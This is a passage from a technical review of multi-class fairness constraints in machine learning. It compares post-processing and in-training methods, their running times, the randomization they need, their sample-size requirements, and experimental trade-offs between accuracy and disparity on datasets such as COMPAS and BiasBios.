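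LinearPost can also be used when people's groups are unknown, by weighting each group's offset by the predicted probability that the person belongs to that group. In the example, a defendant who is 70% likely to belong to group B gets an offset for a medium sentence of 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.04 = +0.016. With probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, this defendant still receives a short sentence, while one who is 95% likely to belong to group B gets an offset of +0.036 and a medium sentence. If a person's features contain no information about their group, the offset is zero.

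The other criteria need more complicated adjustments because they depend on the true class, which nobody knows at the time of prediction. The method again substitutes predicted probabilities. When the group is known, multi-class equal opportunity multiplies each class's probability by a factor instead of adding a constant. Equalized odds gives each class the score

p(y) + Σ p(j) v(y, j, s)

where the sum runs over all possible true classes j. If the model too often gives long sentences to people in group B whose true class is medium, the rule can lower the long score in proportion to the probability of medium. With two groups and 28 classes, equal opportunity has 56 such weights and equalized odds has 1,568.

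Predicting people's groups makes the method vulnerable to errors in that prediction, especially at tight tolerances. Xian and Zhao construct a two-class case in which a perfect classifier already meets the tolerance, but the group predictor overestimates the gap. If the tolerance and the true gap are both 0.02 and the estimated gap is 0.04, the method halves the gap by misclassifying half of one class, raising the error rate from zero to 25%. If both are 0.10 and the estimate is 0.12, the error rate rises to about 8%. They also show that the fairness guarantee can still hold with an imperfect group predictor if its probabilities are correct on average among people with the same predictions.

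The offsets are also specific to one decision rule. If a court later wanted fewer long sentences overall, it would have to solve the program again, because lowering the long score for everybody might affect the groups differently.

### How long the linear program takes

Xian and Zhao timed the linear program on a large cloud server at a tolerance of 0.001. The times below, in seconds, exclude training the underlying model. For the two-class data sets, "equal opportunity" covers only the favourable class.

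| Data set | Groups | Classes | People | Model | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| | | | | Boosted trees | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2 | 2 | 1,847 | Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| | | | | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ACSIncome, two classes | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | Logistic regression | 4.90 | 4.26 | 5.73 |
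| | | | | Boosted trees | 5.14 | 4.20 | 6.21 |
| | | | | Neural network | 4.74 | 4.18 | 5.72 |
| ACSIncome, five classes | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | Logistic regression | 18.23 | 19.76 | 76.75 |
| | | | | Boosted trees | 15.67 | 17.25 | 88.48 |
| | | | | Neural network | 15.86 | 17.56 | 82.09 |
| BiasBios (occupation) | 2 | 28 | 55,080 | BERT language model | 38.98 | 41.46 | 2,826.37 |

For statistical parity, the time depends mostly on the number of main unknowns, which is the number of people times the number of classes. BiasBios has about 1.5 million of them and five-class ACSIncome about 580,000. In every row, the time is roughly 20 to 30 microseconds per unknown, whether the program has two classes or 28. An averaged constraint would keep all these unknowns, so on BiasBios it could save at most part of the 39 seconds.

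When no class is left out, equalized odds has C times as many fairness constraints as statistical parity on the same data set, where C is the number of classes. On Adult, this doubles the constraints and raises the adjustment time by about a fifth. On five-class ACSIncome, there are five times as many constraints, and adjustment takes four to six times as long. On BiasBios, there are 28 times as many, and adjustment takes 73 times as long, or 47 minutes instead of 39 seconds.

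Waiting 47 minutes is acceptable for a single adjustment, but comparing 20 tolerances would take about 16 hours if each took as long. Running time is therefore a reason to hesitate over full equalized odds with dozens of classes, but not over per-class constraints for statistical parity or recall.

### Other ways to find the adjustment

Xian and Zhao compare LinearPost with a two-class method by Chen and colleagues (2024), which has a similar decision rule but finds the weights by grid search on labelled data. The search time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so Xian and Zhao capped it at 5,000 combinations. That is plenty for one or two weights, but 28-class statistical parity has 27 free offsets, and trying only two values for each would require 134 million combinations. The grid search sometimes reached a smaller disparity than LinearPost, but took much longer.

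Denis and colleagues avoid both the grid and the large linear program by searching for the offsets directly. They minimise

Σ over groups s of the average in group s of [P(s) × highest adjusted score] + τ Σ |β(y)|

where the adjusted scores are the ones given earlier. With 28 classes, this function has only 28 values of β to find, however many people are in the sample. It is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The second term charges for every offset in proportion to the tolerance, which is why classes comfortably within the tolerance end up with none. The function has kinks where a person's best class changes, so Denis and colleagues smooth it before applying a standard optimiser. They fit the offsets on people whom the model did not see in training. When they reused the training data in simulations, the adjusted model could be less fair than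 the original.

Another method, FairProjection (Alghamdi and colleagues, 2022), changes the probabilities themselves. It searches for new probabilities that satisfy the fairness constraints while staying as close as possible to the original ones, which is known as an information projection. According to Zhang and colleagues, it multiplies the class probabilities by factors that depend on the group. If a group's factor for the medium class is 1.1 and its other factors are 1, probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 become about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 after rescaling to sum to one.

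FairProjection returns probabilities, which is useful when a person makes the final decision. However, fair probabilities do not guarantee fair labels. The method also aims to stay close to the original probabilities, which is different from aiming to make the fewest errors. In tests by Xian and Zhao, FairProjection ran out of memory on equalized odds with several classes. Denis and colleagues report that it did not seem to achieve exact parity in their experiments.

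### Why exact parity can need random predictions

Suppose a model sorts defendants into two types and gives everyone of the same type the same probabilities. Type 1 makes up 30% of group A and 50% of group B. A deterministic rule must treat everyone of the same type and group alike, so the share receiving a long sentence can only be 0, 30%, 70% or 100% in group A, and 0, 50% or 100% in group B. These rates match only if everyone receives a long sentence or no one does. A randomized rule can give long sentences to all type 1 defendants in group A and to each type 1 defendant in group B with a probability of 60%, so that both groups have a rate of 30%. With a tolerance of 0.20, randomness would be unnecessary, because rates of 30% and 50% would be close enough.

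Decision trees and other models with few distinct outputs create such ties. Denis and colleagues assume that ties have zero probability, and make this true in practice by adding a random number of at most 0.00001 to each probability. Xian and Zhao add similar noise and show that it raises the expected error by at most half the noise's maximum size times the number of classes. For noise of at most 0.0001 and 28 classes, this bound is 0.14 percentage points.

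Few people usually receive labels that depend on chance. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution in which the number of people with random predictions is at most the number of binding fairness constraints. On BiasBios, that limit is 56 of the 55,080 people for statistical parity and 1,568, or almost 3%, for equalized odds.

Equalized odds can require randomness even without ties, because the model may predict one group better. Suppose a two-class model recognises 80% of the true positives in both groups, but wrongly flags 10% of the negatives in group A and 30% in group B, and no threshold makes group B's predictions as good as group A's. The rule can equalise the rates by making group A's predictions worse. If it ignores the model for a randomly chosen two sevenths of group A and flags 80% of that subset at random, group A also has a recall of 80% and a false positive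 rate of 30%. LinearPost does this by amplifying the noise for the better-predicted group.

Xian and Zhao suggest removing the noise and accepting a tolerance above zero to avoid treating people with identical files differently. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this change by building random and non-random versions of two methods on four data sets, with a tolerance of 0.001 for statistical parity. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every case. The non-random version had a larger disparity in seven of the eight comparisons, but the biggest increase was only from 0.019 to 0.029. Even the random versions had disparities between 0.005 and 0.055, well above the tolerance, so ties were probably a smaller obstacle to meeting it than errors in the estimated probabilities.

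### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Earlier proofs of the offset rule assumed that ties never occur. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. They require only that some classifier satisfies the constraints exactly, and one always exists for the three criteria here. They prove that the best classifier computes an adjusted score for each class, with one multiplier per constraint, and picks the class with the highest score, using randomness only to break ties. Chzhen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a wider range of constraints, including limits on how often a model may make no prediction or predict differently from its predecessor.

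The proofs don't say how to break the ties, and the right probabilities can be hard to find. Both papers therefore replace the strict choice of the highest score with a smooth one:

probability of class y ∝ exp(adjusted score of y / temperature)

At a low temperature, the class with the highest score is almost always chosen unless another scores nearly as high. The randomness raises the error rate by at most the temperature times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is one percentage point with 28 classes and a temperature of 0.003. At that temperature, a class is 28 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.01 lower, and about 17 million times as likely as one that scores 0.05 lower.

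Smoothing also makes the multipliers easier to find, because the developer can improve them step by step on unlabelled data. Chzhen and colleagues bound the square root of the sum of squared violations, so their guarantee covers every class at once and violations in different classes can't cancel. One part of the bound reflects how far the search is from finished, and the other reflects errors in the estimated constraints. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, however, a lower temperature weakens the fairness guarantee that a sample of a given size can provide.

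Zhang and colleagues also use their result to train models from scratch. Their training loss gives every class its own weight for each person, so it keeps the information that Boubekraoui and colleagues' method loses by using a single label and weight. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of training rounds is worse, because it grows in proportion to the number of constraints rather than to the logarithm of that number.

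These results describe the best possible classifier when the model's probabilities are correct, but they don't show how well the methods handle many constraints in practice. Chzhen and colleagues include only small illustrations, on the US communities data and a sample of 2,000 people from Adult. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by combining attributes of face photographs to form more and more groups and classes. The table shows their post-processing results for equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.05. The constraint counts include every class.

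| Groups | Classes | Constraints | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 75.77% | 75.17% | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 63.46% | 60.85% | 0.437 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 16 | 2,048 | 56.26% | 46.35% | 0.714 | 0.260 |

Post-processing reduced the disparity by more than half each time. But with 2,048 constraints, it lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points and left a disparity five times the tolerance. Sparse data may have contributed to this, along with the number of constraints. The eight groups and 16 classes give 128 combinations of group and true class, and some of these probably contain few photographs, which makes their rates hard to estimate.

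## How much data each class needs

A developer wants to limit disparities among everyone a model will classify but can calculate them only for a sample, so the optimiser enforces each constraint on an estimate. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compares several training methods on COMPAS and reports that, for all of them, disparities on new people differed noticeably from those on the training data, especially when training data were scarce. COMPAS has only two classes. Dividing the same people among more classes leaves fewer in each, which makes the estimates worse.

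The number of people available to estimate each rate depends on the fairness criterion. For statistical parity, each rate uses everyone in a group. Recall and each confusion matrix entry for equalized odds use only the people in one group who belong to one true class.

### Sampling error in a single class

Suppose the true recall for a class is 0.7 in both groups, and the sample contains 50 members of the class from group A and 200 from group B. The standard error of the estimated gap, which measures its typical sampling error, is

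√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The true gap is zero, but 95% of samples would give an estimate between about −0.14 and +0.14, so a tolerance of 0.02 is far too fine for this sample. Most of the error comes from the smaller group, so even unlimited data on group B would reduce the standard error only to 0.065. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 4,200 members of the class from each group.

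Few data sets are that large. BiasBios has 2,002 female surgeons among 388,862 people, so finding 4,200 would take about 816,000 biographies. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 samples from it at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. They trained a model on 70% of each sample and measured its gender gaps on the rest. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 end up in the test set. Most models had lower recall for female surgeons than for male ones, but the gap was reversed in some of the smaller samples. When Jourdan and colleagues compared how much each occupation's gap varied, they had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations because some models never predicted them for one of the genders.

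Gaps in class rates were much more stable than gaps in recall, and class rates are recommended for small samples. However, class rates can change little even when recall collapses. Assuming half the people in BiasBios are women, about 1% of those women are surgeons. If a model went from recognising every female surgeon to recognising none, women's rate of "surgeon" predictions would fall by about one percentage point, less than the two points allowed by a tolerance of 0.02.

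### False alarms across many classes

Checking more classes also creates more chances to find a gap that doesn't exist. If a developer runs 28 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no true disparities, the probability of flagging at least one class is

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76

Independence is a reasonable assumption for recall, because each test uses different people. It fails for class rates, because their gaps add up to zero. The expected number of false flags is 1.4 in both cases, and about 39 for the 784 entries of a 28-class confusion matrix.

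An optimiser is even more prone to false alarms than a significance test, because it responds to any estimated gap above the tolerance. Suppose all 28 classes have the sample sizes in the example above and no true disparity. About 22 would then have an estimated gap larger than 0.02, and the largest gap would typically be about 0.16. Training would change the model to remove these gaps, which exist only in the sample, and could create real ones among new people.

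The standard remedy for audits is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the classes by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed by chance. With 28 classes and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/28, and so on. It then flags every class up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This keeps the expected share of flags that are false below 5%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure works in large samples for groups that don't overlap. Recall tests for different classes have the same structure, so the result should carry over.

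Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance rather than whether it differs from zero. They distinguish certifying a violation, where false accusations are the worse error, from screening for one, where missed violations are worse. In the example with 50 and 200 people, certifying a violation of a 0.02 tolerance at the 5% level would take an estimated gap of about 0.14. A class with a true gap of 0.10 would produce an estimate that large only about 30% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model is fair. With their settings, the more sensitive of their two screening tests raises a false alarm for about 13% of groups whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance.

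### What the sample-size theorems require

Xian and Zhao give a bound on how far their adjusted classifier can exceed the tolerance when they fit it on N people. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

disparity ≤ τ + constant × (1/p) × √((C K ln C + ln(K/δ)) / N)

K is the number of sets of people whose rates the criterion compares, and p is the share of the population in the smallest set. For statistical parity, the sets are the groups, so K = G. For equalized odds and multi-class equal opportunity, each set contains the people in one group who share a true class, so K = GC, and a rare class in a small group determines p.

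The number of classes therefore matters much more for recall than for class rates. If there are two equally large groups and equally common classes, and we ignore the small term ln(K/δ), going from two classes to 28 multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by about 67 for statistical parity. For recall, the factor is about 185,000, because K rises from 4 to 56 while p falls from 1/4 to 1/56.

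The theorem also requires a sample of at least C people and at least a constant times ln(K/δ)/p². If female surgeons were the rarest set in BiasBios and δ were 0.05, the second condition would require about 270,000 people times the constant, which the theorem does not specify. In Xian and Zhao's first version, this minimum also grew as the tolerance shrank. The minimum in the current version does not depend on the tolerance, but their bound on the error rate still has a term proportional to 1/τ. Tightening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.02 multiplies that term by five, and offsetting this takes 25 times as much data.

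These figures describe a worst case and probably overstate the effect of rare sets. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(p√N), but the standard error of a single rate, estimated from about pN people, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pN). Based on the standard error, going from two classes to 28 requires only 14 times as much data for recall. Denis and colleagues also use 1/√(pN) in their analysis of statistical parity, where p is the share of the smaller group. Their guarantees are for tolerances that are not too small compared with this value. With 10,000 people and a group that makes up 20% of them, it is 0.022, so a tolerance of 0.02 is borderline.

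Xian and Zhao's theorem is optimistic because it assumes that the model's class probabilities and group predictions are already correct. It covers only the data needed to find the adjustment, and training the model requires additional data.

### Putzel and Lee's test of the data requirement

Putzel and Lee adjust a model using only each person's predicted class, true class and group. For each group, a linear program chooses the probabilities of changing each predicted class into each other class. Suppose the model predicts "medium" for 60% of the people in group B whose true class is medium, and "long" for another 20%. Changing half of group B's "long" predictions to "medium" raises the group's recall for the medium class from 0.6 to 0.7. The developer has to make these changes at random, because always choosing the most probable class can reproduce the original predictions.

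The stricter criterion, term-by-term equality of odds, is equalized odds with a tolerance of zero. The looser one, classwise equality of odds, requires only equal recall and equal false-alarm rates for each class, like the criterion in *Biased Heritage*. The looser criterion needs less data because each false-alarm rate is calculated from everyone outside the class.

The method estimates C² probabilities for each group, where C is the number of classes. With two groups, that is 18 probabilities for three classes and 1,568 for 28 classes. Putzel and Lee warn that the adjustment can make new predictions both less accurate and less fair when the sample is small relative to this number.

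The first tests of the method used 117 synthetic data sets, each with 1,000 people, three classes and two or three groups. Each data set was adjusted eight times, once for each pairing of four fairness criteria with two objectives, and the tests measured the relative change in accuracy and in mean recall over the classes. With three groups, the change in mean recall was 0.18 worse when two classes were rare than when the classes were balanced, but the change in accuracy was 0.07 better. Accuracy can rise when a model stops predicting rare classes. When the objective was to minimise overall error, 30% of the adjusted models stopped predicting at least one class. Such a model satisfies the recall constraint for that class perfectly, because recall is zero in every group. Weighting each combination of group and class equally cut the share of such models to 0.2%, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

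The evidence on sample size comes from four real data sets, because the synthetic ones were all the same size. Putzel and Lee applied the stricter criterion with the weighted objective. They fitted the adjustment on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times. Disparity here is the mean difference between groups over the entries of the confusion matrix.

| Data set | People | People per estimated probability | Disparity before | Disparity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
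|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 1,245 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 326 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 93% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 105 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 74% | 61% |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 78% | 41% |

When Putzel and Lee fitted and tested the adjustment on the same people, the disparity fell to zero in all four data sets. When they tested it on new people, the disparity fell in the bar exam data but rose in the other three data sets. They conclude that the adjustment enforces fairness when there are many individuals relative to the number of classes and groups.

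The direction of this conclusion is plausible, but the only positive evidence is the bar exam data set, which is not very convincing. Its mean recall was only 36% before the adjustment and 33% after it. With three classes, a model that gives everyone the same prediction also has a mean recall of 33%. The groups may therefore have ended up with similar confusion matrices partly because the predictions carried so little information. The three failures are better evidence, and they show that even three classes can be too many for a data set of a few thousand people.

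### Merging classes, loosening tolerances and pooling estimates

The simplest remedy is to use fewer classes. Putzel and Lee merged seven levels of cannabis use into three, and left out the two most severe obesity categories because some combinations of gender and weight had too few people. Combining four classes of equal size halves the standard error, but mistakes between the merged classes no longer count. If a developer merged surgeons with physicians, a model that labelled every female surgeon a physician would have perfect recall for the merged class. Leaving classes out is a greater loss because it removes any check on the people in them, who may have the most at stake.

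A developer can instead keep every class and allow rare ones a larger gap. Chzhen and colleagues write equalized odds with a separate tolerance for each combination of group and true class, which makes this easy to implement. For example, each tolerance could be two standard errors of the gap. With a recall of 0.7, the tolerance would be 0.02 for a class with 4,200 members in each group and 0.13 for a class with 100 in each. The optimiser then reacts less to noise, but people in rare classes get weaker protection against real disparities.

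Pooling keeps the same tolerance and improves each estimate by using data from related groups or classes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this for small groups of people by fitting a regression across groups that share an attribute such as age. The same idea could work for related classes. Suppose the true recall gaps across all classes have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a rare class has an estimated gap of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.07. A standard pooling formula gives the rare class's own data a weight of about one third, so the pooled estimate is 0.10.

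The pooled estimate is a better guess on average, but if the rare class has a true gap of 0.20, it understates that gap by half. Per-class constraints are meant to catch such exceptions. *Model-based metrics* (2021), which also pools small groups, reports narrower confidence intervals but cautions that nothing substitutes for better data and that pooling makes the groups' estimates correlated, so an error in one can spread to others.

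### Why averaging does not solve the problem

When data are scarce, the average recall gap across classes can be estimated more precisely than the gap for each class. If 28 independent gaps each have a standard error of 0.07, their equally weighted average has a standard error of only about 0.013. But constraining the average instead leaves the gap for a rare class as uncertain as before, and the developer no longer reports it. If the weights follow class frequencies, a class with 2% of the people and a true gap of 0.40 adds just 0.008 to the average, so a tolerance of 0.02 would not reveal it.

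Unsigned summaries have the opposite weakness, because sampling errors can't cancel. If none of the 28 classes had a true gap, the mean absolute gap would still be about 0.06, three times the tolerance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes this upward bias for summaries over many small groups, and reports that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, often fail to contain the true value. It warns that excluding small groups to avoid the problem may marginalise them further.

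The case for limiting every class therefore still holds when data is scarce, but a tolerance of 0.02 means little for a class with 50 members in one group. If an audit reports such a class's gap as 0.05 ± 0.14, readers can at least see that nobody yet knows whether the model treats the class's members equally.

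## What experiments show about accuracy and remaining disparity

Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Generation for Classification*, come closest to a direct test of per-class constraints against an averaged one. Their classifiers are sets of simple rules, each of which votes for a class for anyone who meets its conditions. A linear program gives every rule a weight, and each person receives the class with the most weighted votes. The program can limit either of two disparities between groups:

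per class: |P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, A) − P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, B)| ≤ τ for every class y

overall: |P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | B)| ≤ τ

Lumadjeng and colleagues distinguish "disparate mistreatment per class" from "overall disparate mistreatment". The per-class version requires groups to have equal error rates within each true class. Because a class's error rate is one minus its recall, this is the same as multi-class equal opportunity. The overall version requires groups to have equal accuracy, so recall gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the per-class version as stricter, but it guarantees the overall one only when the groups have the same mix of true classes.

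### Per-class and overall limits on the same data

Their most detailed results are for COMPAS, with African-American and white defendants as the groups and a tolerance of zero. Three versions took their rules from different kinds of model that combine many decision trees, and a fourth generated its own from single trees. The table compares each constrained version with the ordinary model it came from. Gaps are in percentage points, and the per-class figure is the sum of the gaps for the two classes.

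| Source of rules | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, per-class limits | Accuracy, overall limit | Sum of class gaps, before and after | Overall gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.1% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 35.1 → 6.6 | 5.4 → 2.9 |
| AdaBoost | 74.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 26.0 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 3.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 75.2% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 29.0 → 2.8 | 4.9 → 4.0 |
| Decision tree | 73.3% | 72.4% | 72.9% | 12.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 3.9 |

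An overall limit can miss large gaps in individual classes. The unconstrained random forest's class gaps average almost 18 points, but its overall gap is only 5.4, probably because the two class gaps run in opposite directions. All four unconstrained models would pass an overall test with a tolerance of six points.

Per-class limits reduced accuracy only slightly more than averaged limits here. Accuracy under the two kinds of constraint differed by at most half a point in each row, while it varied by about two points between test samples. Some of the accuracy loss under both constraints may come from using fewer rules, since the constrained versions dropped 82% to 94% of the rules in the three larger models.

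Lumadjeng and colleagues scored each constrained model only on the disparity it was trained to limit, so they don't report how large the class gaps remained under the overall limit. That is the most important number for choosing between the two constraints.

Neither constraint removed its disparity completely, even with a tolerance of zero. One reason is that the linear program uses a loss rather than a count of errors. This loss can be above zero for a correct prediction if the vote was close, so two groups with the same average loss can have different error rates. Another reason is that the models were tested on people who weren't in the training data.

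COMPAS has only two classes, but three of the other data sets have more. The table averages the results over the four sources of rules. Disparities are again in percentage points.

| Data set | Classes | People | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, per-class limits | Accuracy, overall limit | Per-class disparity, before and after | Overall disparity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
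| Nursery admission | 5 | 12,959 | 75.2% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 19.9 → 11.1 | 11.9 → 10.0 |
| Student performance | 5 | 647 | 68.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 23.3 → 23.4 | 10.2 → 10.1 |
| Graduate salaries | 8 | 215 | 45.3% | 44.8% | 42.2% | 21.4 → 18.4 | 18.7 → 18.0 |

On the nursery data set, the only large one, per-class limits nearly halved per-class disparity and reduced accuracy by about two points, about the same loss as with the overall limit. The salary data can't support a conclusion because each test sample had about 21 graduates for 16 combinations of gender and class. The per-class disparities for these data sets are too small to be plain sums over so many classes, so they may be averages and are best compared only with each other.

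On the student data, both constraints reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points without reducing disparity. Most of this loss comes from the gradient boosting version, whose accuracy fell from 71% to 48% under either constraint. The fairness constraints may not have caused this drop. In a separate test without them, extracting rules from a gradient boosting model reduced its accuracy on an 11-class data set from 99.6% to 34.2%.

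These multi-class results are also somewhat optimistic, because Lumadjeng and colleagues chose the best tolerance for each data set using the test results. One of the options was a tolerance of 1, which is hardly a constraint.

The reported results include no solving times for either constraint. The difference in solving time is probably small, because the linear program already has one constraint for every person in the training data. With five classes and two groups, the per-class limits add ten fairness inequalities and the overall limit adds two.

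### Scoring systems with fairness limits

Integer programming can in principle find the most accurate model that satisfies a set of fairness constraints and prove that no better one exists. *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet, 2023) uses this approach to train models whose predictions a person can calculate by hand. Each class has a short table of points, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

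One of their models sorts a company's customers into four categories, using at most four lines per category. The score for category D starts at 1, adds 9 for low spending and 9 for belonging to a certain market segment, and subtracts 4 for having at most one year of work experience. A low-spending customer in that segment with more than a year of work experience scores 19 for D.

The program chooses whole-number points between −9 and 9. It has a yes-or-no variable for whether the model misclassifies each person, and another for whether it assigns each person to each class. It minimises the error rate, using fewer lines where this doesn't reduce accuracy. The fairness constraints add up the assignment variables to compare the protected group with everyone else, and apply to every class on a list of "sensitive labels". The developer chooses the list, which can include all classes or only those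 with serious consequences.

The printed equal opportunity constraint divides the number of correctly recognised members of a class by the size of the whole group, when it should divide by the number of group members who belong to that class. If a class makes up 20% of each group, a recall gap of 0.10 would count as only 0.02. The statistical parity constraint doesn't have this problem.

Rouzot and colleagues tested statistical parity on three data sets:

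| Data set | People | Classes | Constrained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 800 | 3 | 1 |
| Wine quality, by colour | 6,497 | 3 | 1 ("medium") |
| Customer categories, by gender | 6,665 | 4 | 4 |

Only the customer data set has a fairness constraint on every class. In the wine data, equal rates of "medium" still allow large and opposite gaps in "good" and "bad".

The experiments used up to 20 tolerances, ranging from 0.01 to the disparity of an unconstrained linear model, and allowed 3, 5 or 10 lines per class. The paper reports substantial reductions in disparity with good accuracy, but it plots accuracy against disparity without tabulating the loss of accuracy at each tolerance. The only fair model printed in full is the customer example, which was 45% accurate. Its equal opportunity gap was 0.006, but the constraint covered only category A.

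Each run had one hour on a single processor core. In tests that limited only the number of lines, the solver proved every model for the synthetic data optimal. For the wine data, the gap between the best model found and the theoretical limit was always below 0.1%, which suggests that some runs ended without a proof. Rouzot and colleagues don't say how many fairness runs reached the time limit. A run that stops early can still return a model that satisfies the constraints, but a more accurate one may exist.

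Constraining every class adds little to the size of this program. With four classes and about 5,300 people in the training data, the program needs some 21,000 assignment variables and 64,000 inequalities to link those variables to the scores. Statistical parity for all four classes adds only eight inequalities. An averaged constraint on class rates would use the same assignment variables, so it would not avoid the hardest part of the problem.

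### Seven data sets with three to six classes

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested per-class constraints on more multi-class data sets than either of these studies did. They used their game between a learner and an auditor to train logistic regression models with a tolerance of 0.05, and evaluated the models with ten-fold cross-validation.

The table compares the unconstrained model with versions constrained for statistical parity or equalized odds. The gaps are maxima of signed differences, so they can understate the largest absolute gap.

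| Data set | Classes | People | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, parity | Accuracy, equalized odds | Gap in class rates, before and after parity limits | Recall gap, before and after equalized odds limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 3 | 1,473 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 0.117 → 0.075 | 0.217 → 0.154 |
| Drug use | 3 | 1,885 | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 0.213 → 0.082 | 0.359 → 0.324 |
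| Law school | 3 | 20,427 | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 0.083 → 0.018 | 0.105 → 0.078 |
| Parkinson's severity | 3 | 5,875 | 47.3% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 0.214 → 0.053 | 0.352 → 0.156 |
| Wine quality | 4 | 6,438 | 45.4% | 45.9% | 46.4% | 0.115 → 0.057 | 0.155 → 0.058 |
| Obesity level | 5 | 1,490 | 66.8% | 68.7% | 64.8% | 0.050 → 0.050 | 0.573 → 0.368 |
| Community crime | 6 | 1,994 | 47.4% | 34.3% | 44.7% | 0.382 → 0.193 | 0.519 → 0.393 |

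The crime data may really have five classes, because the paper lists shares for only five and they add up to 100%.

Accuracy barely changed or rose slightly on the first five data sets. For two of them, this is weak evidence that fairness constraints have little effect on accuracy. The unconstrained wine model was no more accurate than giving every wine the most common label, which is correct for about 45% of them. The Parkinson's model was only about three points more accurate than giving everyone the same label. Since giving everyone the same label is always fair, these models had little accuracy to lose. The other three data sets provide better evidence.

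Considerable disparity often remained, such as a recall gap of 0.37 on obesity, which is far above the tolerance. Part of this is sampling error, since each test sample for the smaller data sets has fewer than 200 cases. The tolerance also applies to each group's distance from the whole population, so two groups can be up to 0.10 apart and still meet it.

Accuracy fell mainly on the crime and obesity data. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that this is because these two data sets have the most classes. Both also have fewer than 2,000 rows, so their results don't separate the effect of many classes from that of little data. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell by at most half a point on the contraceptive and drug data, which are about as small. But the study has no large data set with five or more classes, so having many classes may increase the loss of accuracy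 only when data are scarce.

Results within the two data sets also suggest that the loss of accuracy does not depend simply on the number of constraints. On the crime data, statistical parity reduced accuracy by 13 points and equalized odds by less than three, although equalized odds has at least five times as many constraints. A more likely explanation is that recorded crime levels differ greatly between the groups of communities, which conflicts with statistical parity but not with equalized odds. On the obesity data, class rates were already similar across groups, and parity constraints did not reduce accuracy.

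A third version imposed both criteria and reached 42.6% accuracy on the crime data, eight points more than the version with parity alone. Adding constraints can't raise the best achievable accuracy, so the training method must have enforced parity less fully in the combined version or found a poor solution in at least one case. The combined version left a larger gap in class rates, 0.233 compared with 0.193 with parity alone. The multipliers share a limited budget, which could explain the larger gap, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

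Boubekraoui and colleagues also compared their method with two others. The first, DEMV, resamples the training data and then trains an ordinary model. On the crime data it kept accuracy at 45.7% and left a recall gap of 0.350, both slightly better than the equalized odds version. On the Parkinson's data it did worse, leaving a gap in class rates of 0.169.

The second was Putzel and Lee's post-processing method, which again did badly with small samples. On the contraceptive data, it reduced accuracy from 60.6% to 38.4% and raised the recall gap from 0.217 to 0.687. The constrained logistic regression lost almost no accuracy on the same data, so this result does not show that per-class fairness is impossible there.

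The effect of constraints on accuracy also depends on the model. With logistic regression, at least one constrained version was both fairer and better at predicting in 90.5% of comparisons. With random forests and boosted trees, the unconstrained models performed much better by comparison, and Boubekraoui and colleagues warn that constraints may reduce the quality of these models' predictions. The gains in accuracy for logistic regression may therefore reflect a weak starting model.

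### Results for 28 occupations

BiasBios has many more classes and enough data for most of them. Xian and Zhao fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on a version with about 393,000 biographies, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used 56% of the biographies for training, 14% for post-processing and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The classifier did not receive gender as an input and had to estimate it from the text.

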